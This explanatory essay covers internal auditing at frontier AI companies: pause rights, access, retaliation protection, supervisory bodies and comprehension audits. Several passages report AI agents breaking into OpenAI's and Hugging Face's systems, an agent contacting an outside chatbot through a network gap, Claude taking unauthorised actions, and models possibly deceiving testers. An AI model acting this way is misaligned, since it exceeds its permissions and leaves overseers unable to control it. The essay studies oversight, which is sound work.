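# Internal auditors at AI companies: the power to pause work, access to systems and protection from retaliation

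## What an internal auditor does and what can be paused in AI development

An internal auditor checks how well their organisation manages its risks and reports to the board of directors instead of to the managers whose work they review. The profession dates from the 1930s. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) points out that listed companies, financial firms and public bodies now treat internal auditing as standard.

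Companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have mostly relied on security certificates and tests of a particular model's dangerous abilities, which are narrower checks. In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was giving these companies' boards assurance (evidence-based confidence that a control exists and works) about how each company as a whole makes and enforces its safety decisions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI adds some pressure to provide this assurance. Companies that sign it must make someone responsible for assessing their risk controls and reporting the results to the board, but they can choose who.

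### The three lines model

Schuett (2024) notes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that most listed companies divide up risk management according to the three lines model, which is published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body. The first line is the people who run the operation. At an AI company, these are the researchers who train a model and the engineers who serve it to users, and they are responsible for the risks their work creates. The second line is the specialists who help the first line manage those risks and challenge it when it manages them badly, such as compliance staff, security experts and usually the safety team. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board. All three lines work at the same time.

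Internal auditors differ from safety teams mainly in whom they answer to. The IIA's position paper on the model treats second-line staff as part of management and "never fully independent" of it, whatever their reporting line. Internal audit answers to the board, which hires and fires the head of audit, approves the audit plan and meets the head of audit without managers present. Auditors also get "unfettered access" to the people, resources and data they need. In a survey of 373 heads of internal audit, mostly at US organisations, most had a direct reporting line to the board (Morrison 2026, *Internal Audit Function*). Such a reporting line may not keep auditors independent, though, and Schuett lists capture by senior management among the main weaknesses of internal audit.

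The head of internal audit ranks the company's risks and draws up a plan of which teams and controls to examine over the coming months, which the board approves. Gomez and colleagues sort the possible audits at an AI company into three levels. A model-level audit might check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how the model really behaves. A system-level audit covers the infrastructure around the model, such as whether logs record what staff do with an unreleased version. A governance-level audit examines who approved a release, under what rules, and who overrode whom. Gomez and colleagues rate model-level audits as the most disruptive to development and the quickest to go out of date, and governance-level audits as the cheapest and longest-lasting.

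The three lines model also bars internal auditors from making management decisions. Auditors don't give assurance on anything they were recently responsible for either, because they would be assessing their own work. The IIA replaced its position paper on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*, but kept the restriction on management decisions. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) summarises the auditor's role as giving assurance and advice "without assuming management responsibility or decision-making authority". Halting a training run looks very much like a management decision, so an auditor who could do it would have a power that the profession's own model rules out. Much of the disagreement about auditors at AI companies starts with this conflict.

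### Five roles compared

People use "auditor" loosely for several jobs that differ in what the holder can see and do.

| Role | Employer | What they see | Whom they tell | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditor | The company, but the board appoints and dismisses the head | People, records and systems across the company | The board, usually through its audit committee, and management | Nothing, under the IIA's model |
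| Safety team | The company, as part of management | The models and safeguards it works on | Executives, sometimes a board committee | Usually nothing without an executive's agreement, though a senior safety lead may hold a veto |
| Model evaluator | Usually an outside research organisation, sometimes the company | A model, plus whatever the company shares about it | The company, often the public | Nothing |
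| Outside auditor | Another organisation | Whatever the contract or the law allows | The client, sometimes a regulator or the public | Usually nothing, but can refuse to give a clean report |
| Whistleblower | The company, now or formerly | Whatever the job happened to expose | Someone outside the normal line of management, such as a regulator or journalist | Nothing directly |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, has the authority typical of a second-line role. It recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's published rules for testing dangerous capabilities and choosing safeguards, sets out this process.

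Some organisations fit two rows of the table. METR, a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities, does not see itself as an auditor, but Schuett counts it as one because OpenAI and Anthropic have commissioned it to evaluate their models. In November 2026 METR also became an embedded assessor, an outsider who works inside the company with agreed access. OpenAI opened its offices to METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce under the terms of *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Whistleblowing and internal audit can also overlap. Schuett suggests that employees could take concerns to the internal auditors, who can report to the board when most employees cannot.

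### From data to release

A frontier model goes through several stages, and a company can set approval gates between them, where someone has to decide whether work continues. The effect of a pause depends heavily on the gate at which it happens.

Researchers begin by collecting text and code, building practice tasks and trying out training methods on small models. An auditor who paused something at this stage would hold back one dataset or one experiment and delay a few people's work, and the team could reverse almost any mistake by deleting the data and starting again. But choices at this stage rarely look important enough to need approval. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and that earlier ones, such as which incidents to class as minor, can make the release inevitable.

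The large training run comes next, with thousands of chips working for weeks or months on a single model. During a pause, those chips sit idle or run other jobs. The company loses little progress, because engineers save copies of the model along the way and can resume from the latest one. The company can also discard the finished model, but it will not recover the money it spent on training. Removing a single flaw is harder. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, warn that flaws that reach a trained model are expensive to fix, because the company must retrain it, and that the company may never detect them.

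Post-training then turns the raw model into a useful one. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The clearest pauses so far happened at this stage. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run remained on hold (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons: OpenAI models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test, and a forthcoming model might have reached OpenAI's top risk category for hacking ability. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of about 110 days between major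 model releases. By that rough measure, two weeks is about an eighth of a cycle, which is a large delay if competitors keep going.

A model in post-training can already affect the outside world. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) was working on a search exercise when it found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that monitoring software caught the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. In *Control Room*, the company has since described a central off-switch that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.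 With that switch, most of the delay in a similar case would come from people working out what was happening and who should decide whether to intervene.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) also proposes a gate at this stage, requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Several senior leaders, including the safety lead, the chief scientist and a head of research, would review the documentation, and each could veto the run, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time. The proposal does not create an internal auditor in the IIA's sense, because the people with veto power are managers, some of them responsible for the runs they could stop. It does address a difficulty in undoing post-training. Companies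 use models to write training data for other models and to grade their answers, so restoring an earlier copy of a faulty model may not remove its influence on those other models. OpenAI calls for records detailed enough to trace those uses and remove the effects.

Staff then start using the model for real work, before the public can. OpenAI requires a safety review before this step and another before release. The company keeps the model in a sealed environment during research, but once staff are using it, it can reach the internet, internal Slack messages, source code and company infrastructure, as 日本時事新聞 reports. To pause work at this stage, the company would cut off access for staff and any agents running on the model, which it could do quickly. It could not recall data the model had already sent out, and it would have to search for any bad code the model had added.

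Pausing internal use of a model also slows the whole company, which is a fairly new problem. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. At Anthropic in August 2026, the company's model Claude led 26% of research and development work, meaning that it did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the output. If a flawed model stays in use, it helps to build its successor, possibly before any customer has used either. Bodkin and colleagues add that recent high-profile incidents involved models that the companies had not released, so rules that begin at public release would have missed them. In 2025, Gomez and colleagues found that outside checks also mostly left out internal use.

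Release outside the company is the last stage that can be paused. A pause here delays income and may let a competitor launch first. A company that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw it later, though it cannot undo what users have already done with it. Once the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it cannot withdraw the model because anyone can keep a copy.

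### Four requirements, and a case

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the work while stopping still makes a difference. For an auditor inside an AI company, that comes to four requirements:

- A pause right: authority to stop a defined piece of work until a stated condition is met. A right to recommend stopping is something less.
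- An access right: a standing entitlement to see systems, records and staff without asking the audited team each time.
- Protection from retaliation, which covers lost pay, access or promotion as well as dismissal.
- Written overrides: anyone senior who continues work that the auditor has paused or advised against must put their name and reasons on record.

Suppose an AI company plans to give a new model to all its staff on Friday. On Wednesday, the internal auditor finds that the monitoring system has recorded nothing from one group of machines for nine days. The auditor pauses the rollout until engineers restore the logs and someone reviews the gap. The head of research can overrule the pause only by signing a statement of reasons that goes to the board.

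Without the access right, the auditor would have to ask the training team for the logs, and the team might in good faith send a summary that leaves out the machines with no records. The auditor would still have the other three powers but would not know there was a reason to use them. With access but no pause right, the auditor would file an excellent report on Wednesday afternoon and the head of research would promise a written reply, but staff would have been using the model for a week by the time it arrived. Without protection, the head of research could set the auditor's bonus, and the auditor may then decide to leave nine days of missing logs for next quarter's report instead of pausing the work. Without the rule on written overrides, the head of research could phone the engineers on Thursday and tell them to carry on, and the board would later hear that internal audit had reviewed the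 rollout but not that its pause had been overridden.

The case assumes bad luck or timidity at every step, and a conscientious head of research would make some of the auditor's powers unnecessary. The version in which the auditor has no right to pause work is the most debatable, because the auditor may not need to stop anything if having to sign a statement makes an executive reconsider before Friday.

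### Five views on who should hold these powers

Some people hold more than one of these views. Rosenbacke and colleagues, for instance, want both a written record of overridden warnings and, eventually, an outside supervisor who can stop the work.

1. Auditors should examine everything and report to the board but never stop work, because people who make decisions cannot judge those decisions impartially afterwards.
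2. Auditors should be able to pause work themselves, since a report may reach the board after a step that nobody can reverse.
3. Executives should keep the final decision, provided that whoever overrules a warning explains why in writing.
4. Outside auditors should do the checking from inside the company, because the managers they check do not control their careers.
5. Employees are often the first to see a problem, so the priority should be safe ways for them to report it, outside the company if necessary.

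## Auditors who examine and report but cannot stop work

An auditor who only reports can help a board because non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for their information. Schuett calls this a principal-agent problem because the directors are legally responsible for overseeing risk, but the executives who take the risks also describe them to the board, and may tell it what it wants to hear. When a chief risk officer estimates the size of a risk, the head of audit can tell the board how far to trust that estimate, for instance by reporting that the method behind it is flawed.

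Schuett gives four reasons to distrust an AI company's own tests for dangerous capabilities. The company may never have tested for a particular ability. Results from a laboratory may not carry over to real use. The tests are often run by the people who built the model and want to release it. Most tests also record only what a model does, so a model that learned to deceive its testers could pass. An auditor could examine how the company chose its tests, sit in on discussions of the results, and challenge interpretations that seem too convenient.

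The same reasoning applies to pauses. In 2024 the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all contained commitments to pause work on a model if the company's safeguards were inadequate for the model's abilities. A pause is very expensive, so the people who judge the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate. Schuett wants the auditor to use meetings, interviews and documents to find out whether staff honour the commitment or only go through the formalities. This is a good argument for an auditor without a pause right, because the company has already promised to pause and the board mainly lacks someone it can trust to say whether the conditions for a pause have been met.

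A well-informed board still has to be able to act. Schuett cites OpenAI's directors, who fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, reportedly because they felt he had withheld information from them. Schuett adds that it is hard to tell what an internal auditor would have changed. An auditor might have given the directors better evidence, but they had already used a board's greatest power, and Altman was back within a week.

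Schuett concedes that internal audit has drawbacks. Researchers and executives may find auditors a nuisance, particularly if they fear an audit will expose flaws in their work. An auditor can also slow a release even without the power to stop it. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4. Schuett thinks an internal auditor would plausibly have found flaws in some of the risk assessments and reported them to the board, which could have delayed the release by further weeks or months. Few people know both auditing and AI, and nobody has yet worked out methods for auditing a frontier developer.

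In 2024, Schuett found no sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit function, so the evidence for the benefits comes from other industries. Studies there link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though that may be partly because well-run companies hire better auditors. Schuett also mentions a worry from research on outside auditing that an organisation may care more about the appearance of an audit than its substance.

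### What to audit, who should do it and how often

Gomez and colleagues ask how an AI company would set up such a function, starting with what auditors should examine. Each of their three levels of audit misses some risks. Auditors who test a model directly examine the source of the danger, but they don't learn whether someone could steal the model's weights. Auditors who test the surrounding systems can say whether staff would notice a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) but not how often jailbreaks succeed. Auditors who examine governance may find well-run committees in a company whose technical controls are failing. In 2017 the credit agency Equifax had documented its risks and its procedures for handling incidents, but attackers still got in through known vulnerabilities that staff had not patched. Covering all three levels costs the most, but auditors can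 then catch at one level what they missed at another.

The company also has to decide whom to employ as auditors. In-house auditors know how safety work is done in practice and can check months later whether a team fixed what it promised to fix. They also work within the company's security controls, so sensitive data does not have to leave the company. However, outsiders may doubt their independence, and auditors recruited from the company's safety team will need a cooling-off period before they audit controls they helped to design.

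An outside firm can start sooner and brings established methods and experience of how other companies handle the same problems. It looks more independent, though it may also be selling consultancy to the company it audits. It knows the company's technology least well, and the company has to share more sensitive material with it than under any other arrangement. If the company refuses to share that material, the audit will be shallow.

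Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, in which a head of audit inside the company sets the plan, brings in specialists for particular audits and can keep the most sensitive evidence in-house. Their example is METR's review of a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR worked mainly from Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not itself inspect most of the sensitive evidence. This protects secrets well but makes the outside check depend heavily on the company's answers. A company can also change its arrangements as it grows. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced all its internal auditing in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

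Deciding how often to audit is harder, because findings at an AI company go out of date quickly but every audit takes time from the people under review.

| Frequency | Where it works best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | Governance and systems that change slowly | Findings may be out of date within months |
| Every three or six months | Areas that are changing fast or recovering from an incident | Takes a lot of time from auditors and from the teams they audit |
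| On demand, over six to eight weeks | A sudden problem that the audit plan did not foresee | Gives only limited assurance, and may disrupt a team that is still dealing with the problem |
| Continuously, with automated checks | Logs, access controls and other systems that produce data | Expensive to build, handles sensitive data, and someone has to audit the tools |

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing cyberattacks that used its models. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work. Gomez and colleagues use this change to show how an annual plan can send auditors to last year's problems. Even on-demand reviews take six to eight weeks, between a third and a half of the roughly 110 days between major model releases. Only automated checks are likely to produce findings in time to affect a particular release or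 training run. An auditor who relies on ordinary audits will mostly tell the board whether the company's approval gates work in general, after many of the decisions made at those gates have been carried out.

### What the profession and the EU require

The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) took effect on 9 January 2025, according to Grant Thornton's *New Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024). The Standards define independence as freedom from conditions that impair auditors' ability to work without bias, and they make the board responsible for protecting it. The board must authorise the appointment and removal of the head of audit, while senior management only gives its views. At least once a year, the head of audit must confirm to the board that the audit function is still independent and report any incident that may have compromised its independence. For example, managers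 might withhold records, press auditors to change a finding or cut the budget until the auditors can no longer do their job.

The audit charter, which the head of audit writes and the board approves, sets out these arrangements. It must state the purpose of internal audit, the range of its work, its position in the company and whom it reports to. The IIA suggests but does not require that the charter also explain how auditors get access to data and staff and how they should handle disagreements with managers. An AI company would do well to include both, since the training team may have good security reasons for refusing access and the two sides will need a way to settle the dispute.

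These rules leave management with some influence. The board has to give senior management its views on the head of audit's performance and pay, which implies that management may make the final decision. The IIA also recommends that the head of audit report to the chief executive on administrative matters. Its non-binding guidance warns companies against basing auditors' pay mainly on feedback from the managers they audit. Wolters Kluwer (2024) points out that the board's duties under the standards are mandatory. But if a company's structure does not allow independence, the standards tell the head of audit to document the limits and any safeguards, without providing a way to change the structure.

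When managers accept too much risk, the standards call for the head of audit to raise it first with the managers responsible, then with senior management, and finally with the board, which decides what to do. Resolving the risk is not the auditor's responsibility. The IIA recommends recording the risk, management's reason for not acting on the auditor's advice, the name of the person who accepted the risk and the date of the discussion. This record is close to a written override, except that the auditor writes it and the executive does not have to sign it.

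The EU's code of practice divides responsibility much as the three lines model does. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* asks companies to make the executives who run research or products responsible for the risks from their models. Another executive, who must not run those activities, supports and monitors the work. A board committee oversees the process, and a separate party gives the board, or another suitable independent body, assurance that the process is adequate.

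That party could be a head of internal audit or a sub-committee. The Code calls for the support of "an internal audit function, or equivalent", and for outside assurance "as appropriate", so a company could meet its terms without setting up an audit department. At smaller companies, the board can review the arrangements itself. The assurance role carries no power to stop work. Signing the Code is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

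### The argument against a pause right

The main objection to giving auditors the power to pause work is that they would later have to audit their own decisions. Suppose the auditor in the earlier case pauses Friday's rollout because of the missing logs. Engineers restore the logs, the auditor approves the repair, and the rollout goes ahead. Six months later, the board asks for an audit of how the company decides when staff can use a new model, and the auditor has to review their own decision to approve the repair.

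The IIA calls this danger self-review bias. Its standards presume that auditors are not objective about any activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. Major models come out so often that ordering a single pause could prevent an auditor from assessing that activity for about three model generations.

The problem also extends to work the auditor never pauses, because an auditor who could have stopped a training run but let it continue has, in effect, approved it. If the run goes badly, an honest account would have to include the auditor's own failure to stop it. Managers could also start to treat the absence of a pause as permission and check the work less carefully themselves. An auditor who cannot stop work can criticise a decision without having taken part in it.

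The usual reply is that one person can pause the work and another can review the pause. The IIA's standards provide a way to do this. Heads of audit sometimes take on other jobs, such as running compliance, even though auditors are not supposed to make management decisions. The standards allow this if the charter records the extra duties and safeguards. Someone else must then audit those areas, such as an outside firm that reports separately to the board. If the extra job is temporary, an independent third party must also audit the area for 12 months after the job ends. A head of audit could hold the power to pause work on similar terms, with an outside auditor reviewing how it is used. The company could instead give that power to a safety executive and ask internal audit to review the executive's decisions, which would need no special arrangement.

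This reply answers the objection in principle, because the conflict arises only when one person does both jobs, but it would be harder to put into practice. Under those rules, two members of the same audit team would not be separate enough. The company would also need more of the scarce people who understand both AI and auditing. If the auditor could pause any work, the outside reviewer would have an enormous job, because the reviewer would have to consider everything the auditor had allowed to continue.

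Most of these difficulties shrink if the auditor can pause work only at a few approval gates and for reasons fixed in advance, such as missing logs. Self-review is therefore a good reason to keep an auditor's right to pause work narrow and to have someone else check how the auditor uses it, but it doesn't justify ruling out that right altogether.

### WorldCom and Wells Fargo

The best-known success for auditors who can only report came at WorldCom, a large American telephone company. In the spring of 2002, its internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, found that accountants had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary running costs, mostly fees for using other companies' networks, as investments. This let WorldCom spread the costs over several years and report profits when it was making losses.

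Cooper reported day to day to Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, who was behind the scheme. Sullivan asked her to postpone the audit. She went to the chair of the board's audit committee instead, and about two weeks later, on 25 June 2002, WorldCom announced that it had fired Sullivan and had misstated about $3.8 billion of costs. The total later rose to around $11 billion. Arthur Andersen, the outside auditor, had approved the accounts for 2001.

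WorldCom's arrangements were poor by today's professional standards. The IIA gives a very similar case as an example of impaired independence, in which the head of audit reports to the chief financial officer and audits a department that officer runs. Cooper's direct route to the audit committee made up for this, because Sullivan could ask for a delay but could not stop the committee from hearing about the problem, and because the committee acted on what it heard.

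Once WorldCom's auditors knew about the fraud, a right to pause work would have added little, because the false entries were still in the company's books, where anyone with access could check them, and the company could correct its accounts. But the entries went back more than a year, and the company filed for bankruptcy within a month of the announcement, so the discovery came too late for most investors. Two weeks is quick for a board, but it would be far too slow if the auditor had found a model already sending data out of the company, or if the company planned to publish a model's weights the next morning.

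Regulators can take action against auditors who they believe reported too little. Staff at Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, were under pressure to meet sales targets and opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. In January 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, began proceedings against David Julian, the former chief auditor, and Paul McLinko, a former executive audit director. Global Relay's *OCC settles with ex-Wells Fargo internal auditors for $150,000* reports that the OCC accused them of failing to detect, document and escalate the misconduct.

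The OCC first sought $2 million from Julian and raised its demand to $7 million after he refused to settle, according to American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*. An administrative law judge sided with the regulator in a preliminary ruling. In January 2025 the OCC (2025) announced penalties of $7 million for Julian and $1.5 million for McLinko, and orders restricting their future conduct. Both appealed. On 25 April, before the appeal court ruled, the OCC (2025) settled for $100,000 from Julian and $50,000 from McLinko, and issued new personal cease-and-desist orders against them.

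The regulator then gave up even more in its last case against a former Wells Fargo executive. In January 2025 it had fined Claudia Russ Anderson, the risk officer for the bank's retail division, $10 million and banned her from the industry after finding that she had failed to credibly challenge the bank's sales incentive system. *Claudia Russ Anderson v. OCC*, a case record kept by Law360, shows that the OCC dropped both the fine and the ban in October 2025, and American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* reports that she paid nothing.

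Because the cases were settled, no appeal court decided whether the auditors had failed in their duties, and the smaller sums do not show that they were blameless. If the OCC's account is right, the power to pause work would probably not have helped, because auditors who did not tell the board about widespread misconduct are unlikely to have shut down the sales operation over it. Russ Anderson's case suggests that giving that power to a risk officer instead might not have helped either.

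Personal penalties could give auditors a reason to speak up when their managers would prefer them not to. Julian's $7 million fine would have been a strong warning to other heads of audit. The $100,000 settlement is a much weaker one, although Julian also spent more than five years fighting the case. The commitments in the EU's code of practice apply to the company that signs, so a head of audit who kept quiet about a dangerous model would not face a penalty under the Code.

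## Auditors who can pause work

The main argument for letting auditors pause work is that a report can arrive too late. In May 2026, engineers at OpenAI noticed that AI agents in the company's internal tests were making unauthorized connections. Nobody understood what this meant until an audit in July, and in the meantime the agents broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and Hugging Face's. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that this delay of about two months occurred even though OpenAI had full access to its own records.

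An auditor who can only report has to understand a problem before writing anything useful about it. In May, such an auditor could have told the board little more than that some traffic looked odd. An auditor with the right to pause work could have stopped the tests until someone explained the traffic. The case for stopping them is clearer in hindsight, because a large company's logs contain plenty of odd traffic, most of it harmless. Still, a report can't replace the right to stop work on partial evidence. More training also takes place during the same delay each year, since the computing power companies use for training grows four- to fivefold annually, according to Gomez and colleagues.

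In December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. But Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The pledges come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that gives no one the power to stop anything. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, compared forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven.

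### A supervisor inside the company

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each frontier company have a supervisory team inside the company with an employee's access, outside funding and the power to halt certain actions. Companies have begun to offer the access. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving it to a team from METR, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The outside funding and the power to halt work are still missing.

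The money would come from a pooled fund that all the participating companies would pay into and an independent body would run, so that no company could punish its own supervisor by cutting the budget. Anthropic seems to agree with the principle. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it from the inside, although the company says pooled or government funding would be better.

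The supervisor could stop only what appears on a short, published list. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest three entries:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of ability
- letting AI agents work outside a sandbox, meaning a sealed test environment.

A short list keeps the supervisor out of most decisions, which eases the self-review problem. However, the third entry might not have covered the OpenAI incident, because it applies when someone decides to let agents out, and the agents at OpenAI got out without such a decision. The list would need another entry for continuing a test after signs that its agents have escaped.

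Before stopping work, the supervisor would normally follow a written escalation path, taking a concern first to a named senior person at the company, then to the board and finally to the independent body. Each step would have a time limit. Without one, a company could win most arguments by answering slowly. Rosenbacke and colleagues don't say how long each step should take, but even a day would be too long if a model were already sending data out. For such cases they want a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend.

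One person would have the power to stop work. They would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them. Rosenbacke and colleagues reduce the question of independence to "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension".

Much therefore depends on the independent body, which does not exist yet. It would have five to seven members serving fixed three-year terms, and the companies it judged would have no seat. Only a majority of the other members could remove a member. No contributor could supply more than 20% of the body's money, so it would need at least five contributors.

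Rosenbacke and colleagues describe this body as a small group that reads companies' public answers about who controls what and says whether the answers are adequate. It would not inspect models or act as a regulator. But it would also have to decide whether an emergency stop on a training run should continue, which requires technical evidence and people who can judge it at short notice. To do that, the body would have to be larger and more expert than the one they outline.

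### What needs a contract or a law

A company can pause its own work without outside agreement. Anthropic did so with some of its training after its model Claude took unauthorised actions, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026). A company's board can also write a right to pause work into the internal auditor's charter, with the safeguards that the IIA requires for extra duties. But the board can later remove that right, and outsiders may never hear of either decision. Perez notes that Anthropic rolled back the training of one model in February 2026 and froze some of its reinforcement learning environments in April, but disclosed neither until August.

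Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want companies to start by publishing how they make such decisions. Each company would publish a map showing who can stop what, who can overrule them and who must be told. It would also publish how long each new model took to build, how long an independent team took to check it, and which checks it requires before the next big step. These times don't show that a model is safe, because a long check can be a poor one, but a widening gap between them would suggest that the company is starting new work before dealing with what it found in earlier work.

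A company would need a contract to give an outside supervisor the power to stop its work. The contract would have to specify what evidence justifies a stop, how long a stop lasts, how the company can appeal and to whom the supervisor answers. But a company facing a stop on years of work could withdraw from the contract, restructure itself or move the work to another country. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers and cloud providers could make supervision a condition of doing business, but they accept that only a law would bind an unwilling company.

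Existing law provides little power to pause work at AI companies. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Perez points out that this power covers only whether the model is on the market. It would not stop a training run or prevent staff from using an unreleased model. In the United States, no federal law gives anyone the authority to stop a running AI system. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to suspend or shut down a system, but only after a serious incident.

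An auditor with the authority to pause work also needs a working off-switch. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm. In 632 of them, nobody stopped the system because no means of stopping it was in place, though one could have been. Of those cases, 506 lacked legal or institutional authority. But among cases involving systems that act on their own, 30 out of 35 lacked the technology. Most of these 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so they are weak evidence about AI companies. Still, they suggest that a company should test its off-switch before it relies on anyone's right to use it.

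### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose a narrower right to pause research, which applies only when the people responsible for the research cannot explain it. They worry that AI now writes so much of the code at frontier companies that staff approve work they have not understood. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. They would prefer outside auditors to run the audits from inside the company, though an internal audit team could also do it.

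The audits would examine what Bodkin and colleagues call contributions, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. Whoever directed the work is responsible for all of it, including anything AI did.

1. **Selection.** The auditors pick some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team producing far more code while its reviewers comment less. They have a fixed budget of audits, and no team has to give up more than a set amount of time.
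2. **Short notice.** The auditors first study the code, results and records without telling the team. They may drop the audit at this point, with written reasons, unless they chose the contribution at random. If they go ahead, the team gets too little notice to learn what it should already know.
3. **Oral examination.** In a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they built it that way and how it can fail. They can use AI to find and display files but not to analyse them or to answer questions. They must also say when an answer rests on something they learned after finishing the work.
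4. **Grade.** The team passes, passes on conditions or fails. For every important aspect, at least one person must be able to answer. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the whole field lacks that knowledge. A single critical gap is enough to fail.
5. **Pause.** After a failure, the company holds back every release that depends on the contribution, including releases to its own staff. Repeated failures cost the team its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases.
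6. **Appeal.** The team or its managers can appeal to a review board, which relies mainly on the record of the original meeting so that nobody gains time to study. The restrictions stay in force until the board rules or the team repairs the problem.
7. **Verified repair.** An executive is responsible for the repair and has a deadline. The restrictions end only when the auditors have confirmed that it worked.

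If the meeting does not happen in time, the work goes on hold as though the team had failed. This rule is useful because it stops a team from avoiding a pause by being too busy to meet the auditors.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the examination with a fictional case, which Claude drafted and they edited. A team has built software that tries many ways of adjusting a model and automatically passes the best result to other teams. The team leader explains the design well. An auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the leader replies that the software leaves it out of the ranking. When the auditor asks to see where this happens, a colleague finds that the software replaces missing scores with the median of the completed runs. A run that crashed could therefore beat runs that finished, and nobody in the room knows whether this has happened. The team fails the examination, although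 other staff had reviewed every code change and all the automated tests had passed.

In a second fictional case, an engineer reruns a test after a strange result, reports only the second run and admits having no good reason for leaving out the first. The engineer passes, with advice to be more careful, because the audit tests understanding, not the quality of the work. By the same logic, a team that fully understood a reckless experiment would pass. Comprehension audits could supplement but not replace the supervisor's list of actions.

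The scheme protects the people under audit as well as the auditors' independence. A failure must not lead to discipline or count against anyone in a performance review, and auditors should make allowances for anxiety, disability and limited fluency in the language. Without this protection, staff would have a strong reason to bluff. The protection may be hard to enforce, though, because managers receive the report and may remember that someone could not explain their own code when deciding promotions.

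Research and engineering leaders enforce the pause under rules the company has adopted in advance, and the auditors check that those leaders comply. This gives the auditors less power than they would have if they could order people to stop work, and it leaves them fewer management decisions to review later. The pause also depends on the managers whose releases it delays.

### How many audits it takes

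Auditors could examine only a small share of a company's research, so Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits would reveal a general loss of understanding. If a fraction p of all contributions would fail an audit, a randomly chosen contribution passes with probability 1 − p, and n of them all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

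If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, auditors who do 17 audits have just over a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, because the probability that all 17 pass is 0.75^17, or about 0.0075. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits give them a 58% chance, and they need 90 audits to reach 99%.

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
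|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

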